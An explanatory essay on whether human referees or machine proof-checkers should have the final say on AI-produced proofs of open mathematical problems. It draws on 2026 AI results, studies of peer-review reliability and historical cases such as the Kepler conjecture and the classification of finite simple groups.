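# Should human verification be the final arbiter when AI claims to have solved an open mathematical problem?

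## What it means to settle a claimed proof

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered with a proof. A proof is an argument that starts from assumptions mathematicians accept and reaches its conclusion by steps that allow no exceptions. Even overwhelming numerical evidence leaves a question open, because a pattern may hold in the first billion cases a computer tries and fail in the next one.

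For about a century, the job of deciding whether a claimed proof is correct has fallen mostly to referees, the experts a journal asks to judge whether a paper is correct, new and important, and to colleagues who read the paper afterwards. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous open problems. No person had read these proofs in full, but computers had checked them, in some cases before any mathematician could explain why they worked. Mathematicians, journals and prize committees now have to decide whether humans should still make the final judgement.

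### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians normally write prose proofs, in ordinary mathematical language and for human readers. Here is one, showing that two even numbers add up to an even number: let a = 2k and b = 2m; then a + b = 2(k + m), which is even. Anyone who knows school algebra will find this complete, but it doesn't explain why 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m), and it assumes that k + m is a whole number. Research papers skip far larger steps and rely on specialists to fill them in. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe mathematicians' proofs as often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions and not free of small mistakes. Acceptance is therefore partly social. As Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* explains, a proof usually counts once other mathematicians have analysed it and judged it correct.

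A formal proof skips nothing. Its author writes it in a computer language in which a machine can check every step, using software known as a proof assistant. The one most mathematicians use is Lean, together with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that people review. In Lean the fact about even numbers looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
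    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm]; ring⟩
```

The first two lines are the formal statement that if a and b are integers, and each is twice some integer, then a + b is also twice some integer. The other three lines are the proof. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof.

The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. If the author had carelessly typed `∃ n, a + b = n` in the second line, the statement would mean only that a + b equals some integer, which is trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof of it, even though the statement would no longer require a + b to be even. So mathematicians have to ask of any formal proof whether its statement captures what they mean by the original problem, a property called fidelity.

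### Four results from 2026

On 8 September the AI company OpenAI published a proof, in both prose and Lean code, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can "blow up". This means that if a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started work, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

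On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the claim that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof only as formal code. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) counts 17,374,215 lines of Lean, alongside a four-page note that does not contain the argument. Alpöge also tried to produce a prose version. It passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*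 (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, which for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) are ad − bc and ad + bc. The determinant is quick to compute even for large matrices, but the theorem shows that the permanent cannot be computed by any comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications. The companies proved slightly different bounds, which Aaronson sets out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes a number of operations that grows at least like exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial in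 n. Each proof was released as both prose and code. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news article of 25 November. At that date no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof.

The latest of the four is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated 4 December: there is a space that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere continuously, but not by a smooth correspondence with a smooth inverse. This result also comes in both prose and code, but the two cover different ground. The lead paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere with a tool called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof instead uses a count of objects called monopoles, and establishes that one counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional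 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof leaves out the papers' further claims, including that there are infinitely many such spheres. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped to develop the programme behind the Khovanov argument, was delighted by the news and noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The joke depends on how quickly expectations have changed, since a year or two earlier hardly anyone would have expected a new research paper to come with a formal proof.

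The reason was the labour that formalisation required. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses that figure and assumes that a page of research takes twenty times the effort. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would then have taken 132,800 hours, more than sixty years of full-time work for one person. The factor of twenty is a guess, but no plausible correction brings the total close to 17 hours. Autoformalization, in which AI translates prose mathematics into formal proofs, has made the machine's check fast, but a person still needs as long as before to read a proof.

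### What "is it solved?" asks

People who ask whether a problem is solved may be asking different questions. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who took up Lean after having a proof rejected by a journal, separates five things that journals have traditionally asked the same referee to judge: correctness, fidelity, significance, understanding and credit.

A proof is correct, or valid, if each step follows from the ones before it. A kernel checks the steps against a fixed set of rules and axioms, and anyone can have the computer list the axioms a given proof used.

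A person has to judge whether a theorem matches the problem mathematicians meant, as the Navier–Stokes result shows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, set out the problem in 2000 as four alternative statements. A and B would mean that fluids always stay smooth; C and D would mean that they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. By the institute's wording, that answers the question. But a mathematician who had taken the problem to be about a fluid with no outside force could fairly reply that OpenAI's September theorem was about something else, and that the unforced version was solved only on 20 November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof. Checking the proofs with a kernel would not have shown which version is "the Navier–Stokes problem". Quanta Magazine's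 *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also assigns humans the further step of confirming that the Lean statement is logically equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

Understanding comes in degrees. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A blowup proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first because it has a human-readable paper. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof was second, since its strategy is broadly clear but its paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean. All three had formal versions, so the ranking reflects how close each result is to an intelligible proof,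 one whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and reuse, rather than doubts about validity.

Mathematicians can easily judge whether a solution to a famous problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, is new and important. Judging solutions to less famous questions takes real work, and there is suddenly a lot of it to do. De Toffoli and Duede mention hundreds of further AI solutions to open questions that OpenAI released in October alone.

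Credit is the most bitterly disputed of the five. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of unpublished work with Alpöge and adopted its method, and that OpenAI denied it. But a dispute over credit is no reason to doubt a proof, because whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who found it.

These questions can be answered at different times. By 21 November, it was clear that the Riemann proof was valid, that it proved the intended statement, and that it was important. But hardly anyone understood it. Fukui reports that even Alpöge wrote of not yet having mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

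### Three meanings of "human verification"

The phrase "human verification" is just as ambiguous. In its strictest sense, it means that a person follows every step of the proof and finds each one sound. This is hardly practical for the Riemann code as released. A reader who spent one second on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 600 days, and one second is not enough to understand a line of Lean. Proofs by human mathematicians do not always meet this standard either. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors who each understand one part, and "Nobody understands the whole thing."

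A weaker demand is that people leave the steps of the proof to the machine and check that the formal statement means what it should, that the code proves that statement, and that the checking software is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records an effort of this kind. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people rebuilt the code on their own machines, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. People had mechanical help even with these checks. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the company where Alpöge works. His public log is in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

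Settling a proof can also mean that the mathematical community absorbs it over months or years. Specialists read it, explain it in seminars, find shorter arguments and use its ideas elsewhere, and confidence grows as the result remains consistent with related mathematics. This process has begun for an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians were working through the proof in October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled it out among recent AI proofs because human experts had unpacked it.

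The verdict depends on which of these meanings someone has in mind. A mathematician who insists on a person reading every step had to withhold judgement on the Riemann hypothesis in late November. One who wants people to check the statement and the procedure could accept the proof on 21 November, a day after its release. One who waits for the community to absorb the proof would have said the process had barely begun.

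### The final arbiter

A final arbiter is the judgement that settles a dispute about a claimed proof and that no other check overrides. It is needed only when checks disagree or one is missing, as when a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof that experts cannot follow, or when experts endorse an argument that no machine has checked. If an expert finds a prose proof convincing and the kernel accepts its formal version, there is no dispute to settle.

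One position is that people must have the last word. De Toffoli and Duede hold that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, a file that a proof checker accepts but nobody understands is not yet a proof in the full sense.

The other position is that a machine check should have the final say. Fukui argues that once people have fixed a statement and its assumptions, a proof assistant's kernel can determine whether a submitted proof establishes that statement, and peer review is no longer needed for that purpose. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs certify correctness to a level "considerably beyond what we'd normally demand" of a journal paper. Aaronson would still want to hear from experts about any real technical problem, and Fukui still leaves it to people to choose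 the statement beforehand and to work out afterwards why it is true.

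## How human referees check a proof and how reliable they are

Whether people should have the last word on a proof depends partly on how well they judge proofs, and mathematicians have gathered little evidence about this. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), a sociologist's study, gives the fullest account of what referees do. It draws on interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and on 100 reports by referees who had checked proofs. Most of the journals ranked highly, and the editors were describing their own profession, so their accounts may be more favorable than the average journal deserves.

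### From submission to report

Editors at leading journals judge whether a result is important before they have its proof checked. In a companion article, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), Greiffenhagen traces this order to the early 2000s, when the number of papers grew much faster than the number of experts. The editor asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on how important the paper would be if its proofs were correct. One editor expected this to take between one and five minutes, and another thought half an hour was enough. The senior mathematician reads the introduction, skims the rest and often suggests someone who could check the proof. According to one editor, most rejected papers are just not interesting enough. At some journals a favourable quick opinion is close to a conditional acceptance, and editors there put the paper's chances at 80 to 90%,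 while at others the chances are still below half.

The proof then goes to a technical referee, usually just one, who is often a younger mathematician with more time and more to gain from working through it. Editors told Greiffenhagen that checking a proof is too much work to ask of two people, though they make exceptions for especially important results and for papers that combine several fields. For some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details. A referee typically spends eight to ten hours, but one worked on nothing else for about six weeks.

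Few of the mathematicians interviewed go through a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, pass quickly over steps they could carry out themselves, and slow down where they can't see how the author overcame a difficulty. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier attempts on the problem that the difficulty had to be there. Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. Practice varies, however. Greiffenhagen cites a 2014 survey in which Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber found no agreement among 54 mathematicians on whether a referee should check every detail or may trust certain authors.

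Referees take a good deal on trust. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part". Most journals let referees see who wrote a paper, and editors admitted that established authors get a lighter check, at least in areas where they have a good record. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports a small experiment in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments. Their opinions of identical arguments depended on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or an undergraduate.

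Referees rarely recheck the published theorems that a paper cites. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) points out that a new theorem therefore depends on the refereeing of the papers it uses, and of the papers those use in turn.

The wording of referees' final reports varies widely. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection certified that "everything is correct". Another wrote "I did not check everything in detail" but was comfortable with the overall structure. Journals normally keep these reports confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely anyone checked a published paper. The American Mathematical Society asks only that the referee be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy and leaves the main responsibility with the author. At best, then, publication means that a competent person checked the places where errors were likely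 and found none that the author couldn't fix.

### How often errors get through

Geist and colleagues quote the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, who complained, "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He meant that someone reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right.

Editors are only a little more optimistic about referees. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 of them in 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five thought checking some was enough. The editors, who read the referees' reports, estimated on average that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61.3% for top journals and 42.5% for middle-ranking ones, but each group had about four editors, so the decimals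 mean little.

Geist and colleagues also examined whether referees of the same paper reach the same verdict. Since mathematics journals seldom use two referees, they took their data from conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means that referees agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Giving half credit for near agreement, the researchers found a kappa of 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science ones. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. Referees of theorems do seem to agree unusually well, but they were agreeing on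 whether to accept a paper. Two referees who both skip the page with the error will agree too.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, although the material was far easier than anything in a research journal. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they had usually found a fault, which is stronger evidence than not finding one.

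A later experiment was more reassuring. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. There was strong consensus that the ordinary ones did. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and expected colleagues to differ. Mathematicians therefore seem to share a standard for ordinary proofs, though the calculus experiment shows that they can still disagree when applying it. Neither experiment reproduced the hardest part of refereeing, which is finding one bad step among hundreds.

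Nobody has a good estimate of how many published papers are wrong. Joseph Grcar found that mathematicians seldom publish corrections. The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes his argument that mathematicians probably make errors as often as other researchers, and that a culture of perfection discourages them from discussing mistakes. This is an inference, because a count of corrections leaves out unreported errors.

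In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Lamport (2022) examined 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes papers after publication. Bergman had read the papers more carefully than most reviewers do. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error, and that 11 of those reported a false result. Two of the papers with false theorems had relied on other papers in which Bergman found mistakes, the kind of inherited error that Geist and colleagues had in mind. The sample is small and comes from Bergman's own field, ring theory, and Lamport alone decided which mistakes were serious.

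Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI models to look for errors on a far larger scale. Rivin reports error rates from 3.6% of papers in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category for history and overviews, both based on partial samples of a few hundred papers. These figures deserve little weight because they rely on the models' judgments, the papers come from a preprint server rather than journals, and Rivin gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and zero in others.

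Errors get past even the most demanding journals. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two cases from the *Annals of Mathematics*. One is a 1994 paper on the Busemann–Petty problem. The problem is whether one symmetric convex body must have a smaller volume than another if every slice through its centre is smaller than the other's matching slice. The paper answered no for dimensions four and above, but a 1999 paper proved that the answer in dimension four is yes. The other case is a 2004 paper that the journal did not retract until 2023, though a counterexample to its main result had been known since 2006.

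### Why readers missed Voevodsky's mistake

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found a serious error in one of his own best-known papers. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false and could not be repaired. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published a corrected argument in 2006. Fukui mentions a second case, a well-known 1991 paper in which Voevodsky made a false claim.

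Voevodsky told the magazine Nautilus that readers "hardly ever" check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they already know to be correct. Referees use the same two cues to get through a paper in ten hours. The errors that survive are therefore likely to be in passages that look routine, which another reader using the same cues will probably skip too. According to Nautilus, the discovery frightened Voevodsky so much that he lost his passion for a new line of research. He could not be sure of avoiding another mistake, and nobody was likely to be checking.

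### What a referee's approval is worth

The harm done by such habits depends on how many of the submitted proofs are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of claimed solutions to famous problems are right, and that a referee passes 95% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Of 2,000 claims, 100 are right, and the referee passes 95 of them. The other 1,900 are wrong, and the referee passes 380. Of the 475 approved proofs, 20% are right.

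One way to catch more errors is to ask three referees and accept a proof only if all of them pass it. This helps less the more often they miss the same errors.

| Who approves the proof | Right proofs approved | Wrong proofs approved | Chance that an approved proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 95 | 380 | 20% |
| Three independent referees | 86 | 15 | 85% |
| Three referees who share some blind spots | 86 | 192 | 31% |
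| Three referees with identical blind spots | 95 | 380 | 20% |

Before anyone reads the proof, the odds that it is right are 1 to 19. Each approval from an independent referee multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so three approvals multiply them by about 107, to roughly 5.6 to 1, or an 85% chance. The "some blind spots" row assumes that 10% of wrong proofs contain an error no referee would notice, and that each referee independently passes one in nine of the other wrong proofs, so a single referee still passes 20% of all wrong proofs. Adding more such referees could never raise the chance that an approved proof is right much above a third, because 190 wrong proofs would get past all of them.

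The same referee's approval would be much more reliable for ordinary papers. If 80% of submissions were correct, a single approval would raise the chance that a paper was correct to 95%. A journal can therefore have good reason to trust its referees on routine work, even if they read proofs of famous conjectures just as carefully and most of the ones they approve are wrong.

Human readers and AI tools can miss the same gap in a proof, as happened in economic theory. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) discusses a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize. More than 2,000 works cited the paper in the forty years before Toda and a co-author published a counterexample to one of its propositions. The proof assumes that the interest rate settles at a particular value, without ruling out that it grows without limit. Toda then gave the paper to four AI tools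 from different companies, and all initially judged the result correct or essentially correct. They acknowledged the gap only after Toda steered them towards it. Without that steering, their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

### What referees do well

In the invented example, the referee rejects 1,525 proofs, only five of which are correct. A rejected proof has about a 1 in 300 chance of being correct, so a referee's rejections can be very reliable even if their approvals are not.

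Fukui's rejected paper shows how quickly an expert can judge that a proof is probably wrong. It claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle one, and advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean. Doing so exposed the gap. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the proof required that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The reviewer's advice saved a journal from having to search sixty pages for the error. As Fukui says, though, the reviewer had only predicted an error, and a correct proof by an unknown author might well have received the same response.

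When referees do read closely, they can find errors that experts have missed. Nick Katz attended a lecture course in which Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and noticed nothing wrong. As a referee in 1993, Katz emailed Wiles question after question, and one of them exposed a fundamental flaw that took Wiles about a year to repair.

According to Greiffenhagen, referees seldom find a fatal mistake. Usually they report a step that they cannot follow, and the author either supplies the missing argument or, occasionally, discovers that there isn't one and withdraws the paper. The number theorist Andrew Granville, in *Accepted proofs* (2023), opposes hiding authors' names from referees. He argues that when referees find a mistake in an anonymous paper, they tend to assume the author should have known better, and explain it tersely instead of helpfully. He also thinks familiarity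 makes checking quicker and more accurate, though it risks favouring conformity. But Voevodsky's readers missed the error because they were familiar with him and the style of argument.

Editors make a modest claim for refereeing. One told Greiffenhagen that it "adds a bit of certainty", and some journals refuse papers that rely on results no journal has yet accepted. Mathematicians usually find the remaining errors when they try to use a theorem, and the person who finds an error is often the theorem's author. This works well for results that people use, but an error in a paper nobody reads can remain indefinitely.

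Recent machine checking provides some evidence that refereeing at the top of the profession is reliable. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers published since 2020 as formal statements in Lean and posted them on a public site where anyone could submit formal proofs. By 2 October 2026, 40 of the 50 had a formal proof. Nine of the papers contained slips in the published statements or definitions, but essentially all were trivial. For example, one theorem about polynomials fails in degree 2 and should require a degree of at least 3, and another paper omits the condition that a certain set must be non-empty.

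A formal proof of one of these theorems shows that the referees accepted a true result, but not that the published proof was sound, because a submitter could prove the theorem in a different way. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean and excludes retracted papers. If false results were as common in the sample as in the papers Bergman reviewed, six or seven of the 50 theorems would be false. Ten still lacked a formal proof in October, so that many could be false, but Browning and colleagues report no refutations.

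AI may make the referee's shortcuts less dependable. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things. He added, "But AI has broken that signal." A referee who slows down where the writing is careless gets less guidance from the prose when an AI model writes the whole proof with the same fluency.

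## Famous proofs that tested or exceeded refereeing

An ordinary paper gets one technical referee, who spends perhaps ten hours on it, while a claimed proof of a famous problem may get a dozen referees, years of seminars, and readers around the world hoping to find a mistake. If human verification should be the final arbiter anywhere, it should be for these proofs, because mathematicians have put the most effort into checking them.

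### Proofs that experts settled by reading

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nick Katz's questions exposed a flaw, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor, a former student. Their two papers filled an issue of the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. Fukui calls this refereeing at its best but stresses that the conditions were unusual, because the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades while the whole world watched.

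A computer has since checked a proof of the theorem. Anthropic announced on 4 September 2026 that its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, contrasts this milestone with the years of human labour that such projects used to take. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the research papers behind it. The code follows Wiles's broad strategy, but some of its intermediate results differ from the published ones. Some apply only to Frey curves, the special curves built from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation. None of the differences that Asher investigated turned out to be a mistake in the literature. That fits the 1995 verdict, though a formal proof of a narrower lemma doesn't verify the broader lemma in the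 paper.

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. The conjecture is about three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no boundary. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, then the space is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending. Fukui describes how other mathematicians wrote long accounts in which they checked Perelman's arguments and filled in missing steps. One of these, by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, takes up more than 300 pages of the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians accepted the proof based on this work. Perelman declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize in 2010.

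Writing out a complete account of a proof is a stricter test than refereeing it, because the writer has to put on paper even the plausible-looking steps that a referee might pass over. Several teams doing this separately are also less likely to miss the same error than several referees skimming the same pages. People were the final arbiter of Perelman's proof in every sense, and their verdict has held. Reaching it took years and was possible only because enough specialists thought the work worth that much of their careers.

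### Calculations too long to check by hand

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and considering the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long but finite list. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that four colours are enough for any map containing it, provided they are enough for all smaller maps. A smallest counterexample therefore can't exist, so no map needs a fifth colour.

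Mathematicians could read the argument that produced the list of configurations for the four-colour theorem, but they couldn't repeat the computer's work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem brought an empirical element into mathematics, since belief in it depended partly on a machine having run correctly. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that also used a computer. Its program has fewer than 3,000 lines, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), so a patient reader could go through it.

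Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Formalising a proof that relies on a program includes proving that the program does what the argument needs. Fukui sees this as the answer to the old worry about trusting the program, because people now had to trust only a small general-purpose kernel instead of code written for one theorem.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was much harder to referee. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer material. Hales's programs came to more than 50,000 lines, and Ferguson redid many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of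 his own code.

The *Annals* had good reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had published a proof of the same conjecture in another journal in 1993, and Hales had answered it with explicit counterexamples. The *Annals* assigned twelve referees to the new proof, who did much of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They could not inspect all the code, so they tested it for consistency and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each step. According to Cambridge University Press's blog, the referees checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to verify everything. They said they were "99% certain". Hales had hoped for swift publication, but Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees "became exhausted and quit", and the full proof did not appear until 2006, nearly eight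 years after submission.

The editors of the *Annals*, one of the most demanding journals in mathematics, then adopted a policy that the computer part of such a proof "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees would instead look at how the authors had guarded against mistakes, so the journal would sometimes publish proofs that nobody had fully checked.

The referees' remaining 1% of doubt was mostly about the code, but the most serious error was in the text. While preparing a more detailed version of the proof, Hales and colleagues found that the published argument treated certain regions as simple polygons without properly showing that this lost no generality. They needed more than a dozen pages to fill the gap. The referees had been right that the conjecture was true and that the method worked, but they had missed an error in the part of the proof that people could read.

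### What Flyspeck settled

Hales had launched the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to produce a formal proof, partly, in his words, "in an effort to bypass the referees". An international team finished it in August 2014, after about 20 person-years of work. The proof has about half a million lines, and a laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The hardest of the three supporting calculations, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 processor hours. The project team, the computer scientist Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee each ran all of it. Because refereeing now included rerunning the check, a single referee could complete the verification that the earlier panel of twelve could not.

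The statement that people had to read was short. If every ball has radius 1, and N is the number of ball centres inside a large sphere of radius r, the formal theorem gives

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

for some constant c that may depend on the arrangement. Dividing by r³ turns the left side into N/r³, which is roughly the fraction of the large sphere that the balls fill. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. A mathematician can check in minutes that this is Kepler's claim.

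People also had to check that the parts of the proof fitted together, because no single run produced the whole theorem. The main run, in the proof assistant HOL Light, proves the conjecture on the assumption that the inequalities hold and that a certain list of graphs is complete. Separate runs prove those two assumptions, the second in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Someone had to confirm that the result proved in Isabelle was the one assumed in HOL Light.

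Flyspeck checked a different proof from the one the referees had struggled with. Hales had rewritten the proof around a new way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, partly because the older version was heading for 600 pages. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report that they corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. They also say they cannot vouch for the original proof, because they did not formalise it. The machine check ended the doubt about Kepler's conjecture, but nobody ever fully answered the question the *Annals* had put to its referees, which was whether the 1998 papers were correct.

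### A proof spread over 500 articles

The classification of finite simple groups was too large to referee for a different reason. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two in a row, or undoing one, gives a transformation that is also in the collection. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, and they play a role like that of prime numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Finding the groups was hard, but much of the difficulty was in proving that none is missing.

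The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, still lacked a full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on that case and published their solution in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. Plus Magazine quotes Aschbacher as saying at the time that, to his knowledge, the work closed the last gap, and so settled the matter "for the moment".

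No referee read the whole proof. Each one judged a single article and assumed the articles it cited were correct. This arrangement is especially bad at revealing a missing case, because a case that nobody has written up never reaches a referee. The few experts who knew the whole field had to notice the gap themselves.

In October 2026 the company Axiom finished the first computer check of the entire classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by mathematicians and engineers, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Unlike Flyspeck, the project stayed close to the historical argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it follows the first-generation proof, so it shows unusually directly what generations of expert readers had missed.

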